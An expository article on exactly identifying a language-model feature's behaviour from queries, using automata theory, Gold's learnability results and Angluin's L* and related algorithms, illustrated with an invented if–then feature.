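# Can the behaviour of a neural feature be identified exactly from queries?

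## Neural features as sets of token strings

A neural feature is a neuron inside a language model, or a direction that a second, smaller network has found in the model's internal state. Its activation is a number computed at each token of a text, where tokens are the words and word fragments the model takes as input. A feature is active on only some texts, and much of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) consists of describing which ones. The standard description is an English phrase such as "days of the week", which usually fits only roughly. Exact identification is a stricter goal. A learner who can run the model on any chosen text and read off the feature's activation tries to find a description that agrees with the feature on every text in a stated domain.

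In 1987, Dana Angluin published an algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from queries. The theory that grew out of it can be used to judge whether a neural feature's behaviour can be identified exactly in the same way. The theory is about sets of strings, so the first step is to represent the feature as a set of strings.

### From activation to yes or no

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which hold a vector for each token and update it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as a single unit in the middle of the MLP that outputs one number. In the Qwen model they study, that output is the product of two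 numbers computed from the token's vector, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) computes a feature's activation in two steps. The encoder first computes z = w·x + b, where x is the model's vector at the current token and w and b are learned weights. The activation is then z if z exceeds a threshold θ, which is learned separately for each feature, and 0 otherwise. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides such autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same design to the Qwen3 models.

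Interpretability work in late 2026 uses both neurons and learned features as units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that most tools use learned features and few use neurons. They argue for going back to neurons, as Cammarata (2026) had a month earlier in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The dispute over which units are worth describing does not change the query problem, because both kinds of unit map a text to one number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as any scalar function of the network's input, whether it comes from a neuron, a combination of neurons or a sparse autoencoder.

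Write f(w) for the activation at the last token of the string w. Fix a number t. The feature's language is then the set of strings

L = { w : f(w) > t }.

For a sparse-autoencoder feature like the one above, t = 0 is the natural choice because the encoder has already set everything below θ to zero. Neurons often have no such built-in cut. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe cutting at 0 if the neuron never outputs negative values, or at a percentile of the neuron's own activations. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the top 5% as active in their simulations. A percentile depends on the texts used to compute it, but once computed, it fixes the set L. A neuron with large negative activations has a further language, the strings with f(w) < −t. The cut discards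 how strongly the feature fires, and moving t can change L a great deal, so any claim to have identified a feature is relative to a threshold.

Interpretability researchers have already treated descriptions as sets of strings. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret English explanations this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for a set containing "2000", "2003", "the year before 2002" and so on. The explanation is right on a test set if the neuron's activation is above zero for exactly those test strings that belong to the set. If a test string has several tokens, they take the highest activation among them. The definition of L uses only the last token, which loses no information because in most language models each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the tenth token,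 for instance, depends only on the first ten tokens. Running the model once on a text of 500 tokens therefore shows, for each of its 500 prefixes, whether that prefix is in L.

### Automata and grammars

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols. Here the symbols are the model's tokens. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 on which much of this research began, has 50,257 tokens. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a language, in the technical sense, is any set of strings.

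A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states. It begins in a fixed start state and reads a string one symbol at a time. A table gives the next state for each current state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the machine accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. A language, which is a set of strings, is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

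The context-free languages include every regular language and some others. Each is generated by a context-free grammar, a finite list of rewriting rules that each replace a single placeholder with a sequence of symbols and placeholders. For example, the rules "S becomes ( S ) S" and "S becomes nothing" generate all strings of balanced parentheses, nested to any depth. This language is not regular, because a finite automaton would have to track how many parentheses are open, and that number has no upper limit.

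Features whose activity depends on the order of tokens do occur in real models. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, went through thousands of features by hand and built a pattern language for them; among their patterns is one for a politician's last name when it follows the politician's title. A simpler, invented feature is enough to show how the theory works. Let the symbols be "if", "then", the full stop "." and x, which stands for any other token. The feature is active when the last token is "then" and an "if" came earlier in the same sentence. Three states suffice:

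| State | What the string so far looks like | Active? | next on "if" | next on "then" | next on "." | next on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no "if" in the current sentence | no | B | A | A | A |
| B | an "if" in the current sentence, last token not "then" | no | B | C | A | B |
| C | an "if" in the current sentence, last token "then" | yes | B | C | A | B |

On the string "x then . if x then x", the automaton passes through A, A, A, B, B, C and B. The feature is active only at the second "then", because the first has no "if" before it.

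The symbol x stands for the other 50,254 tokens in GPT-2's alphabet. Written out over the full alphabet, the same automaton has 3 × 50,257 = 150,771 table entries. The short version is right only if the feature treats those 50,254 tokens alike. A person who invents the example can stipulate this, but someone who studies a real feature has to find out whether it is true.

### One state for each class of prefixes

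A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 can be used to determine whether a different table could work with only two states. Two prefixes u and v belong to the same class if, for every continuation w, including the empty one, the strings uw and vw are either both in L or both outside it. Myhill and Nerode proved that L is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite. In that case, the smallest automaton for L has exactly one state per class and is unique except for the names of its states.

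If an automaton for L is in the same state after u as after v, it will give the same answer after any further symbols, so u and v are in the same class. An automaton therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. Conversely, the classes can serve as states. The symbol a leads from the class of u to the class of ua. This does not depend on which member of the class one picks, because if some string w distinguished ua from va, then aw would distinguish u from v. The start state is the class of the empty string, and a class is accepting if its members are in L.

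In the example, the continuation "then" separates "if" from x, because the feature is active at the end of "if then" but not at the end of "x then". The empty continuation separates "if then" from both, because the feature is already active at the end of "if then" but not at the end of "if" or x. There are therefore at least three classes, so an automaton needs at least three states, and the table shows that three are enough. The same reasoning proves that balanced parentheses are not regular. Three closing parentheses complete a balanced string after three opening ones but not after two, so each number of open parentheses has its own class, and there are infinitely many classes.

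The theorem gives exact identification a definite target, because a regular language has one smallest automaton, whereas many English phrases may describe a feature about equally well. The classes, and therefore the number of states, depend only on the feature's yes-or-no answers, which are all a learner can observe through queries. The prefixes "if x" and "if x x x" will leave a transformer with different internal vectors, but they count as one state as long as no continuation makes the feature active after one prefix and inactive after the other.

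### Membership and equivalence queries

In Angluin's framework, the learner can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string is in L. For a neural feature, answering this means running the model on the string and comparing the activation at the end with t. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it is right on every string. If it is not, the learner receives a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the feature disagree.

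Suppose a learner of the if–then feature overlooks the role of the full stop and proposes an automaton that is active on every "then" with an "if" anywhere before it. This automaton is correct on every single-sentence string, including "if x then" and "x then". An equivalence query would return a counterexample such as "if . then", which the automaton accepts even though the feature is inactive on it.

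*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) calls membership queries to a neural network trivial and equivalence queries generally intractable. The network can compute an answer for any one string, but checking a proposal would require its answers on all strings, and nobody has a list of those. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss et al., 2017) was the first to use a trained network as Angluin's teacher. It answered equivalence queries using a simplified finite model of the network, so the answers were only as reliable as that model.

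### A feature as a network that accepts strings

Weiss and colleagues worked with whole networks that read a string and accept or reject it. Most of the relevant theory also concerns such networks. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the approach to transformers, again taking the network as a whole. A feature looks like a different case, because it is inside a model built to predict the next token.

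Cutting the model off at the unit's layer removes this difference. Oikarinen and colleagues write a unit in layer l as a function of the input that passes through layers 0 to l only. Layers above l do not affect the activation, so one can delete them. This leaves a shallower transformer that outputs one number, and comparing that number with t turns the transformer into an acceptor of strings. A sparse-autoencoder feature is active when w·x + b > θ, so its acceptor consists of the lower layers followed by a linear function and a cut-off. For a neuron, the acceptor's final step includes part of one MLP block.

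Theorems about acceptors therefore apply to features. If no transformer of a certain kind can accept a certain language, then no feature in a model of that kind has that language, provided that the kind is broad enough to include the extra readout at the end. A theorem that some transformer accepts a language shows only that a feature with this behaviour is possible. Results about extraction need even more care. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* assumes that the network faithfully implements an automaton, which is fair for a classifier trained to near-perfect accuracy on labels produced by an automaton. But a feature is a by-product of learning to predict text, or of training an autoencoder to compress the result, and nothing in that process pushes it towards a simple set of strings.

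### What "exactly" can mean

A description could agree with a feature in three very different senses: on all strings of any length, on all strings that fit into the model's context window (the longest input it accepts), or only on natural text.

The theorems about regular and context-free languages mostly concern all strings, however long, which suits an idealised network without a length limit. A real model with a window of N tokens cannot process a string of N + 1 tokens, so the feature has no value on that string for a description to match.

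Interpretability researchers normally measure agreement on natural text. Yan and colleagues define one version of this as the probability that the neuron and the description give the same yes-or-no output on an input drawn from some distribution, and they estimate it from a sample. Exactness in this sense means a probability of 1, and it depends on the distribution. Shone and Dunlap report that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset, and they list this among the findings that drove researchers away from neurons. Agreement on natural text also leaves out strings that nobody writes. Suppose the if–then feature is also active after ten consecutive "then"s with no "if" before them. A description that omits this would be almost perfect on books and web pages, but wrong on a string that a learner can easily type.

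Tigges and colleagues provide some evidence of how far ordinary text falls short of the full range of inputs a model can receive. They used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This supports the descriptions, since the neurons responded as predicted. It also means that the corpus did not include the neurons' strongest activations, so a description fitted to the corpus alone would have no data on them.

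That leaves the strings that fit in the window, including nonsense. This is the most demanding standard that makes sense for a real model, but it makes every feature trivially regular, because there are only finitely many such strings and every finite language is regular. The same construction works for any feature. Each string gets its own state, each symbol leads to the state for the string with that symbol appended, and the accepting states are those whose strings activate the feature. With the four symbols of the example and a window of ten tokens, this lookup table has 1,398,101 states, for a behaviour that three states capture. With GPT-2's alphabet and its window of 1,024 tokens, it has about 10 to the power 4,814.

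Even nested structure becomes regular in this sense. Balanced parentheses can be at most 512 deep within 1,024 tokens, so an automaton can recognise them with 514 states, one for each depth from 0 to 512 and one for strings that can no longer be balanced within the window. A grammar needs only two rules to describe balanced parentheses, whatever the window size.

If the automaton has to reject every string longer than the window, it must count the tokens it has read. The smallest automaton for the if–then feature then grows from 3 states to 3N − 2, where N is the window length, or 3,070 states for GPT-2. The extra states describe only the window. It is therefore sensible to allow any answer on strings longer than the window, which makes the three-state table exact again. However, Myhill and Nerode's guarantee of a unique smallest automaton then no longer holds in general, because different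 smallest automata may agree on every string that fits in the window and differ only on longer ones.

A finite-state description therefore always exists for a real model, but its size matters. A feature with a short description in English can still need a large automaton. For example, a feature that is active exactly when the twentieth token from the end is "if" needs 2^20 states, a little over a million, because the state has to record which of the last twenty tokens were "if".

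## What a finite number of queries can settle

Suppose a learner has asked a million membership queries about a feature, and the three-state automaton for the if–then feature fits every answer. Whether these answers identify the feature exactly depends on what else the feature could be. The description class is the set of candidates the learner considers. It might contain every finite automaton, only the automata with at most n states, or every context-free grammar. In this section, the learner may ask any finite number of queries.

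### One unasked string

If the description class contains all finite automata, with no limit on size, then no finite set of membership queries identifies any feature, however simple.

To see why, suppose a feature has language L, and some n-state automaton recognises L. Let s be a string of k tokens that the learner has not asked about, and let L′ be the language that differs from L only on s. L′ fits every answer the learner has received. It is also regular, because adding a chain of k + 1 states to the old automaton, one for each prefix of s from the empty string to s itself, gives an automaton for L′ with n + k + 1 states. The new automaton starts at the head of the chain and moves along it while the input follows s. At the first token that departs from s or comes after its end, it moves to the state the old automaton would have reached on the same input. Each state in the chain gives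 the same answer as the old automaton would for that prefix, except the last, which gives the opposite answer.

A learner who has asked about every string of up to ten tokens cannot tell the three-state if–then feature from a feature that behaves identically except that it is also active on the string of eleven "then"s. The second feature needs 3 + 11 + 1 = 15 states.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help. L and L′ give the same answer to every query the learner makes, so the learner makes the same queries in both cases and ends with the same description, which is wrong for one of them.

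A learner who asks about every string that fits in the context window has identified the feature on that domain. If the learner leaves out a single string, two regular languages that differ on that string still fit the answers. Without a limit on size, exact identification therefore requires asking about every string.

### Right eventually, without knowing when

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard, identification in the limit. The learner receives an endless stream of data about a language and can revise its guess after each item. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner does not have to indicate when it has reached that point.

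A very simple learner succeeds under this standard. It lists all automata in order of their number of states and asks about every string in order of length. After each answer, it guesses the first automaton on the list that fits all the answers so far. The right automaton is on the list, with finitely many others ahead of it. Each wrong one among these disagrees with the feature on some string, and the learner discards it by the time it has asked about that string. The right automaton never conflicts with an answer, so once the learner guesses it, the guess never changes.

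Over the four symbols of the if–then example, there are 2 automata with one state, 1,024 with two and 4,251,528 with three. The empty string rules out the one-state automaton that is always active, and "if then" rules out the one that is never active. Once the learner has queried every string of two tokens, no two-state automaton fits either. It reaches the correct three-state automaton after at most 341 strings and never changes its answer after that. However, it cannot tell that its answer is final, because the 15-state rival and infinitely many other automata also fit all 341 results.

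*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) restates Gold's result in a form that covers much more than automata. It holds for any class of descriptions that a program can list, as long as the program can also compute each description's answer on any string. Context-free grammars meet both conditions, so this learner would also find a grammar for balanced parentheses.

Gold contrasted this with finite identification, in which the learner may take as long as it needs to answer, but the answer must be right. Chen and colleagues observe that this is possible exactly when every language in the class has a certificate, here meaning a finite set of labelled strings that no other language in the class fits. The one-string flip rules out certificates for the class of all regular languages and for the class of all finite languages. A feature that has been active on three strings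 and inactive on a million others could still be active on a fourth that is longer than any of them.

### Seeing only the texts that activate the feature

So far the learner has received both active and inactive answers. Gold also considered a learner who sees only strings that belong to the language. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string in the language eventually appears. He proved that no such learner can identify a class containing all finite languages and at least one infinite language, even in the limit.

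In *Gold's Theorem and cognitive science*, Johnson gives a proof that constructs, for any given learner, a stream on which that learner fails. Let s₁, s₂, s₃, and so on be the strings of the infinite language.

1. Show the learner s₁ again and again until it guesses the language that contains only s₁. It has to do so at some point, because an endless repetition of s₁ is a legitimate stream for that finite language.
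2. Then add s₂, and keep showing s₁ and s₂ until the learner guesses the language that contains just these two.
3. Continue in the same way with s₃ and every later string.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it fails on a finite language in the class. Otherwise, the stream eventually includes every string of the infinite language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so fails on that language.

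The theorem applies to the regular languages because they include all finite languages and many infinite ones. Positive examples alone therefore cannot identify every regular language in the limit, but strings labelled as inside or outside the language can.

A positive example of a neural feature is a text that ends at a token where the feature is active. Someone given only positive examples of the if–then feature might see "if then", "if x then" and "x . if x then". The descriptions "active on every 'then'" and "active on every token" both fit these examples. No further positive example can contradict either description, because both cover every text that activates the feature. Running the model once on "x then" refutes both, because the feature is inactive there.

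In *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) calls this problem over-generalisation and uses Angluin's 1980 theorem to explain that it is essentially the only obstacle. A learner can identify a class from positive examples if and only if each language L in the class has a telltale set and some program can list these sets. A telltale set is a finite set of strings from L that is not contained in any other language in the class that is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen this set, it can guess L because the correct language cannot be a proper subset of L. In the class of all regular languages, an infinite language has no telltale set, because any finite set of its strings is itself a smaller language in the class.

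Johnson points out that the theorem applies to every function from sequences of examples to guesses. This includes learners that prefer simple descriptions and learners that treat the long absence of some kind of text as evidence that the feature is inactive on it. To learn classes of this kind, a learner needs something more, such as explicit negative examples.

Under the theorem, however, a learner must succeed on every possible stream, including the contrived one in the proof. If the examples are a random sample, a string's absence is better evidence that it is not in the language. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi report that for a wide class of languages a learner can recover, from samples alone, the exact process that generates the strings. Researchers who describe a feature from its activating examples usually start with the texts that have the highest activations, which are not a random sample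 of the texts that activate it. If they also see the tokens at which the feature was inactive, they have negative examples, but only from texts in which the feature is active somewhere.

A limit on the automaton's size removes Gold's obstacle. There are only finitely many automata with at most n states, so we can form a finite telltale set for L by taking, for each proper subset of L in the class, one string of L that the subset lacks. The learner guesses a language in the class that contains every string seen so far and has no proper subset in the class that also contains them all. This guess is eventually right, but the learner cannot know when, because it cannot tell whether the next activating text will force it to guess a larger language. A size limit helps much more when the learner can make membership queries.

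### What a size limit changes

Suppose we know that some automaton with at most n states describes the feature. Two such automata that accept different languages disagree on some string of at most 2n − 2 symbols. Querying every string up to that length therefore leaves only one candidate language, which determines the feature's behaviour on strings of every length.

Chen and colleagues prove this for an alphabet of two symbols, and their argument works for any finite alphabet. It shows how to construct the smallest automaton from the answers. Assume that this automaton has n states, with n at least 2.

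First, every state can be reached by a string of at most n − 1 symbols, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. Second, any two states can be distinguished by some continuation of at most n − 2 symbols. The accepting and non-accepting states form two groups, which can be split further by how their members respond to continuations of one symbol, then two, and so on. Each extra symbol splits at least one group until no further splits are possible, because if one more symbol makes no difference, adding more won't either. In the smallest automaton, every state ends up in its own group, and getting from two groups to n takes at most n − 2 steps.

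To find out where a symbol leads from a given state, the learner needs a string that reaches the state, the symbol, and continuations that distinguish the possible destinations. Each query joins the string, the symbol and one continuation, so its length is at most (n − 1) + 1 + (n − 2) = 2n − 2. The answers on strings up to this length fix every entry of the table. If the smallest automaton has fewer than n states, shorter strings suffice.

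For the if–then feature with n = 3, the limit is four symbols. The number of strings to ask about is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341.

One run of the model gives the activation at every prefix, so 256 runs on strings of four tokens cover all of these except the empty string.

Querying strings of up to three symbols would not be enough. One rival automaton differs from the correct one in a single entry, so that after an "if" and a "then", the token x leads back to state A instead of to B. In this rival, the "if" has no further effect once some other token has followed the "then". The rival agrees with the if–then feature on all 85 strings of up to three symbols and first differs on "if then x then". Eight three-state automata fit those 85 answers, because the next state after C could be A or B for each of "if", the full stop and x. No learner could determine from those answers alone which one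 is correct. Chen and colleagues prove in general that when a learner receives the answers on all strings up to some length, no method of guessing can succeed with a shorter length than the method of choosing the simplest description that fits.

These figures treat x as a single symbol. GPT-2's full alphabet has 50,257 symbols, so there are 50,257⁴, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁸, strings of length four alone. At a million runs a second, testing them all would take about 200,000 years. Querying every string is the simplest method, but a learner who also receives counterexamples can be far more selective about which strings to query.

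The learner has to get n, the maximum number of states, from a source other than the queries. If n is too high, the learner only has to ask about longer strings. Raising n from 3 to 15, for example, raises the maximum length from 4 to 28. But if n is too low, the learner may be wrong without noticing. If the true feature is the 15-state one that is also active on eleven "then"s, a learner who assumes at most three states will ask its 341 questions, find exactly one language that fits, and stop with the wrong description. The answers can show that n is too low only if no automaton with at most n states fits them.

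### When a program can compute the stopping length

The limit of 2n − 2 depends on special properties of automata. For other description classes, Chen and colleagues give a general criterion. They assume that a program can list the descriptions in order of size, that there are finitely many descriptions up to any given size, and that a program can always work out whether a given description accepts a given string (membership is decidable).

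Let N(c) be the smallest length such that any two descriptions of size at most c with different languages disagree on some string no longer than N(c). This number exists because there are finitely many such pairs, and each has a shortest string on which the two descriptions disagree. To know when to stop, a learner must be able to compute N(c) or an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a bound for every c if and only if equivalence is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether two descriptions have the same language.

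Suppose first that a program can compute a limit F(c) that is never below N(c). A program can then decide whether two descriptions are equivalent by computing F(c), where c is the size of the larger description, and comparing their answers on every string of length up to F(c). The descriptions are equivalent exactly when all these answers match, because two descriptions that were not equivalent would disagree on some string no longer than N(c).

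For the other direction, suppose that a program can decide equivalence. Another program can then compute N(c) by going through all pairs of descriptions of size at most c and discarding the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, it tries strings in order of length until the two descriptions disagree, which must happen because they are not equivalent. N(c) is the greatest length at which any of these searches ends. Without the decision procedure, the search would run forever on the first equivalent pair, and nobody could tell it apart from a search that was about to succeed.

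Equivalence is decidable for finite automata, so by the criterion a limit is computable, and the direct argument gives 2n − 2. Equivalence is undecidable for context-free grammars, so no program can compute a limit for them. This is true even of linear grammars, in which each rule has at most one placeholder on its right-hand side. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that idealised transformers with two or more layers have no computable limit either.

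N(c) is still a definite number for each c, and someone might work it out for very small grammars. But no single method can produce a sufficient length for every size. A learner who knows that a grammar of size c describes a feature can therefore use Gold's method and eventually reach a correct grammar, but in general it cannot work out from c how long to continue.

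## Learning a finite automaton from a feature's answers

A learner who knows that three states suffice for the if–then feature can identify it from its answers on all 341 strings of up to four symbols, but most of those answers are redundant. Angluin's L* algorithm (*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, 1987) uses earlier answers to choose each new query and does not need to know the number of states. On the if–then feature, it takes 23 membership queries and two equivalence queries. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) calls L* the classical and most widely used algorithm of its kind. L* assumes that every equivalence query gets a correct answer, which nobody can guarantee for a real network.

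### The observation table

The learner records the feature's answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a suffix, and each entry records whether the feature is active at the end of the prefix followed by the suffix. The upper part of the table contains the prefixes that the learner uses to reach states. The lower part contains every extension of those prefixes by one symbol, which shows where each symbol leads. At the start, the empty string is the only upper prefix and the only suffix.

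Two prefixes in the same Myhill–Nerode class have the same row, whatever the columns are. The learner provisionally assumes the converse and treats prefixes with equal rows as one state. The table must meet two conditions before the learner can build an automaton from it. *Angluin-Style Learning of NFA* (Bollig, Habermehl and colleagues, 2008) defines them as follows.

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If one does not, some symbol leads to a state that has no upper prefix yet. The learner moves that row's prefix to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
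- The table is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have equal rows, their extensions by the same symbol also have equal rows. If this fails for a symbol a and a suffix v, the two prefixes looked alike but behave differently when av follows. The learner adds av as a new column.

Once both conditions hold, the learner builds a hypothesis automaton with one state for each distinct row in the upper part. The start state is the row of the empty string. A state is accepting if its entry under the empty suffix is "yes". Reading the symbol a moves the automaton from the row of u to the row of ua. Closedness guarantees that the row of ua is a state, and consistency guarantees that prefixes with the same row lead to the same next state.

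The learner then asks an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table, fills the gaps with membership queries, repairs the table and asks another equivalence query.

### A complete run on the if–then feature

The table starts with the empty string in its upper part and "if", "then", the full stop and x in its lower part. The empty string has no last token, so it counts as inactive, and the feature is inactive on the other four strings too. All five rows are therefore equal, which makes the table closed and consistent. The first hypothesis is a one-state automaton that is never active.

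The first equivalence query returns "if then", the shortest string that activates the feature. The learner adds "if" and "if then" to the upper part of the table and their extensions to the lower part. This takes eight new queries, four for the extensions of each prefix, with "if then" counted among the extensions of "if". Of the 13 strings now in the table, only "if then" and "if then then" activate the feature.

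This table is closed but not consistent. The empty string and "if" have equal rows, since the feature is inactive on both. Yet if "then" follows, the feature becomes active after "if" and stays inactive after the empty string. The learner adds "then" as a second column. The column has 13 entries, but the learner already knows three of them, so it asks ten more queries, for a total of 5 + 8 + 10 = 23. The table is now complete:

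| Part | Prefix | Active with nothing added? | Active with "then" added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | no | no | A |
| upper | if | no | yes | B |
| upper | if then | yes | yes | C |
| lower | then | no | no | A |
| lower | . | no | no | A |
| lower | x | no | no | A |
| lower | if if | no | yes | B |
| lower | if . | no | no | A |
| lower | if x | no | yes | B |
| lower | if then if | no | yes | B |
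| lower | if then then | yes | yes | C |
| lower | if then . | no | no | A |
| lower | if then x | no | yes | B |

The three upper rows are all different, so the table cannot be inconsistent, and every lower row equals one of them. The row for "if ." shows that a full stop leads from B to A, and the row for "if then x" shows that x leads from C to B. Read this way, the table gives exactly the feature's three-state automaton, and the second equivalence query confirms it.

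The learner did not assume that there were three states, and it did not query most strings of three or four symbols. Ten runs of the model are enough to get every answer except the one for the empty string, because each run covers every prefix of its text.

### Why every row is a real state

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the feature. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix in the table makes the feature active after one prefix and inactive after the other. The prefixes are therefore in different Myhill–Nerode classes and lead to different states. L* may treat two states as one, but it never splits a state, so the table has at most n distinct rows.

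The algorithm also needs to make progress after each counterexample. The proof that it does starts from the fact that a hypothesis always agrees with its own table. Suppose the automaton is in the state for the prefix u and then reads the suffix av. The symbol a takes it to the state given by the row of ua, whose entry under v is the recorded answer for uav. Because the learner adds av as a column only when v is already a column, the same step applies to the rest of the suffix until nothing remains and the state itself gives the answer.

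Suppose a hypothesis with r states fails on a string w. The learner adds w and its prefixes to the table, then repairs it. Rows that differed before still differ, because the learner never removes a column. If the repaired table had only r distinct rows, each extension would match the same state as before, and the learner would construct the same automaton again. But the table now contains the correct answer for w, and the old automaton gives the wrong one. The repaired table therefore has at least r + 1 distinct rows.

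The first hypothesis has at least one state, each failure adds at least one more, and no hypothesis has more than n. So at most n − 1 hypotheses can fail, and the learner needs at most n equivalence queries. In the if–then run, one counterexample added two states, so only one hypothesis failed instead of the maximum of two. The final automaton has exactly n states, because no smaller one recognises the language.

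### Getting more from a counterexample

To bound the number of membership queries, let k be the number of symbols in the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. The upper part starts with one prefix. Repairs for closedness add at most n − 1 more, because each brings in a new row, and each of the at most n − 1 counterexamples adds up to m. There are at most n columns, because each new suffix separates two rows that were equal. L* therefore asks at most

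(k + 1) · n · (n + m(n − 1))

membership queries, which grows in proportion to kmn² for large values. With k = 4, n = 3 and m = 2, the limit is 105, compared with the 23 queries in the run.

The factor m can make the table very large. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, requires a learner to succeed whichever counterexample it receives, and that counterexample can be long. A counterexample of 1,000 tokens can add 1,000 prefixes to the upper part. Each prefix has 50,257 extensions over GPT-2's alphabet, which makes about 50 million rows.

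Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences*, avoided this overhead by extracting a single useful suffix from each counterexample. Their method replaces the first i tokens of the counterexample with the table's prefix for the state that the hypothesis reaches after those tokens. When i = 0, the counterexample is unchanged, so the feature gives the correct answer for it. When i = m, the counterexample's full length, only the prefix remains, and the feature's answer matches the hypothesis's wrong answer for the counterexample. Since these two answers differ, the answer must change between some two neighbouring values of i.

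Suppose that the learner's first hypothesis, "never active", had met the longer counterexample ". x if x then". This hypothesis has one state, whose prefix is the empty string, so replacing the first i tokens simply deletes them:

| Tokens replaced | String that remains | Active? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | . x if x then | yes |
| 1 | x if x then | yes |
| 2 | if x then | yes |
| 3 | x then | no |
| 4 | then | no |
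| 5 | (empty) | no |

The hypothesis treats "if" like the empty string, but the answer changes when the learner replaces "if" with the empty string before the suffix "x then". Since this suffix distinguishes the two, the learner adds "if" as a new upper prefix and "x then" as a new column. It ignores the rest of the counterexample.

Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, describe the task as finding two adjacent entries that differ in a sequence of zeros and ones that starts with 0 and ends with 1. Binary search does this without filling in the whole sequence, by testing the middle entry and keeping the half whose ends still differ. It needs two queries for the five-token counterexample and about ten for one of 1,000 tokens. They note that the method is tricky to implement and that its correctness has sometimes been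 disputed.

With this change, the table never has more than n upper prefixes or n suffixes. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* derive a limit of (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m membership queries. In their worked example, the target is the set of strings in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The string "bbb" refutes the first hypothesis. It also refutes the second, because the learner has so far extracted only one new state from it. A learner that rechecks its old counterexamples can find such a failure without a new equivalence query.

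### Asking only the queries that separate states

L* fills every entry of each new column, even where the answer cannot change anything. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that avoids this. L# stores all answers in a tree that branches at each symbol, so each string the learner has tried is a path from the root. Two nodes are "apart" if the learner has tried the same continuation after both and got different answers.

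The learner keeps a set of nodes that are all apart from one another and therefore represent different states. It extends each of them by every symbol and tries to match the resulting nodes with known states. A node that is apart from every known state represents a new state. If a node could still match two known states, the learner queries it with a continuation that separates the two, and the answer rules out at least one. When no such step remains, the learner makes an equivalence query.

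On the if–then feature, L# needs 22 of the 23 membership queries. It skips "if then then then", because the feature is already active after "if then then" and C is the only state that fits. Its worst-case limit is of the order kn² + n log m, the same as for Rivest and Schapire's method, but it can need far fewer queries in practice. Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states. It needed between kn and 4kn queries to learn them, which is one to four for each combination of state and symbol. All the algorithms they compared needed similar numbers of queries once those used to test hypotheses were included.

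Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, proved a limit for L# in Agda, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The total number of queries of both types is at most

(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Wissmann knows of no earlier machine-checked treatment of this kind of learning. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, wrote some of the proof details. Wissmann also proved that if a failed equivalence query returns only "no", without a counterexample, no learner can guarantee success within a number of queries that is polynomial in n.

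In this formula, n is the number of states in a Mealy machine, which produces its output on each transition instead of in each state. A Mealy machine for the if–then feature needs only two states, because states B and C respond identically to every further symbol. They differ only in whether the feature is already active, and a Mealy machine records that on the transition into the state. With k = 4, n = 2 and m = 2, the limit is 34 queries.

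### Fifty thousand tokens that behave alike

All these limits contain the factor k, which is small for a network protocol but very large for a language model. In the if–then run, x stood for 50,254 tokens that behave alike. Without that shorthand, the learner needs separate queries for each token. For "cat", the table contains six strings: "cat", "if cat" and "if then cat", each with and without a final "then". Over the full alphabet, the run takes 6k − 1 = 301,541 membership queries, and all but 17 of them contain one of those 50,254 tokens.

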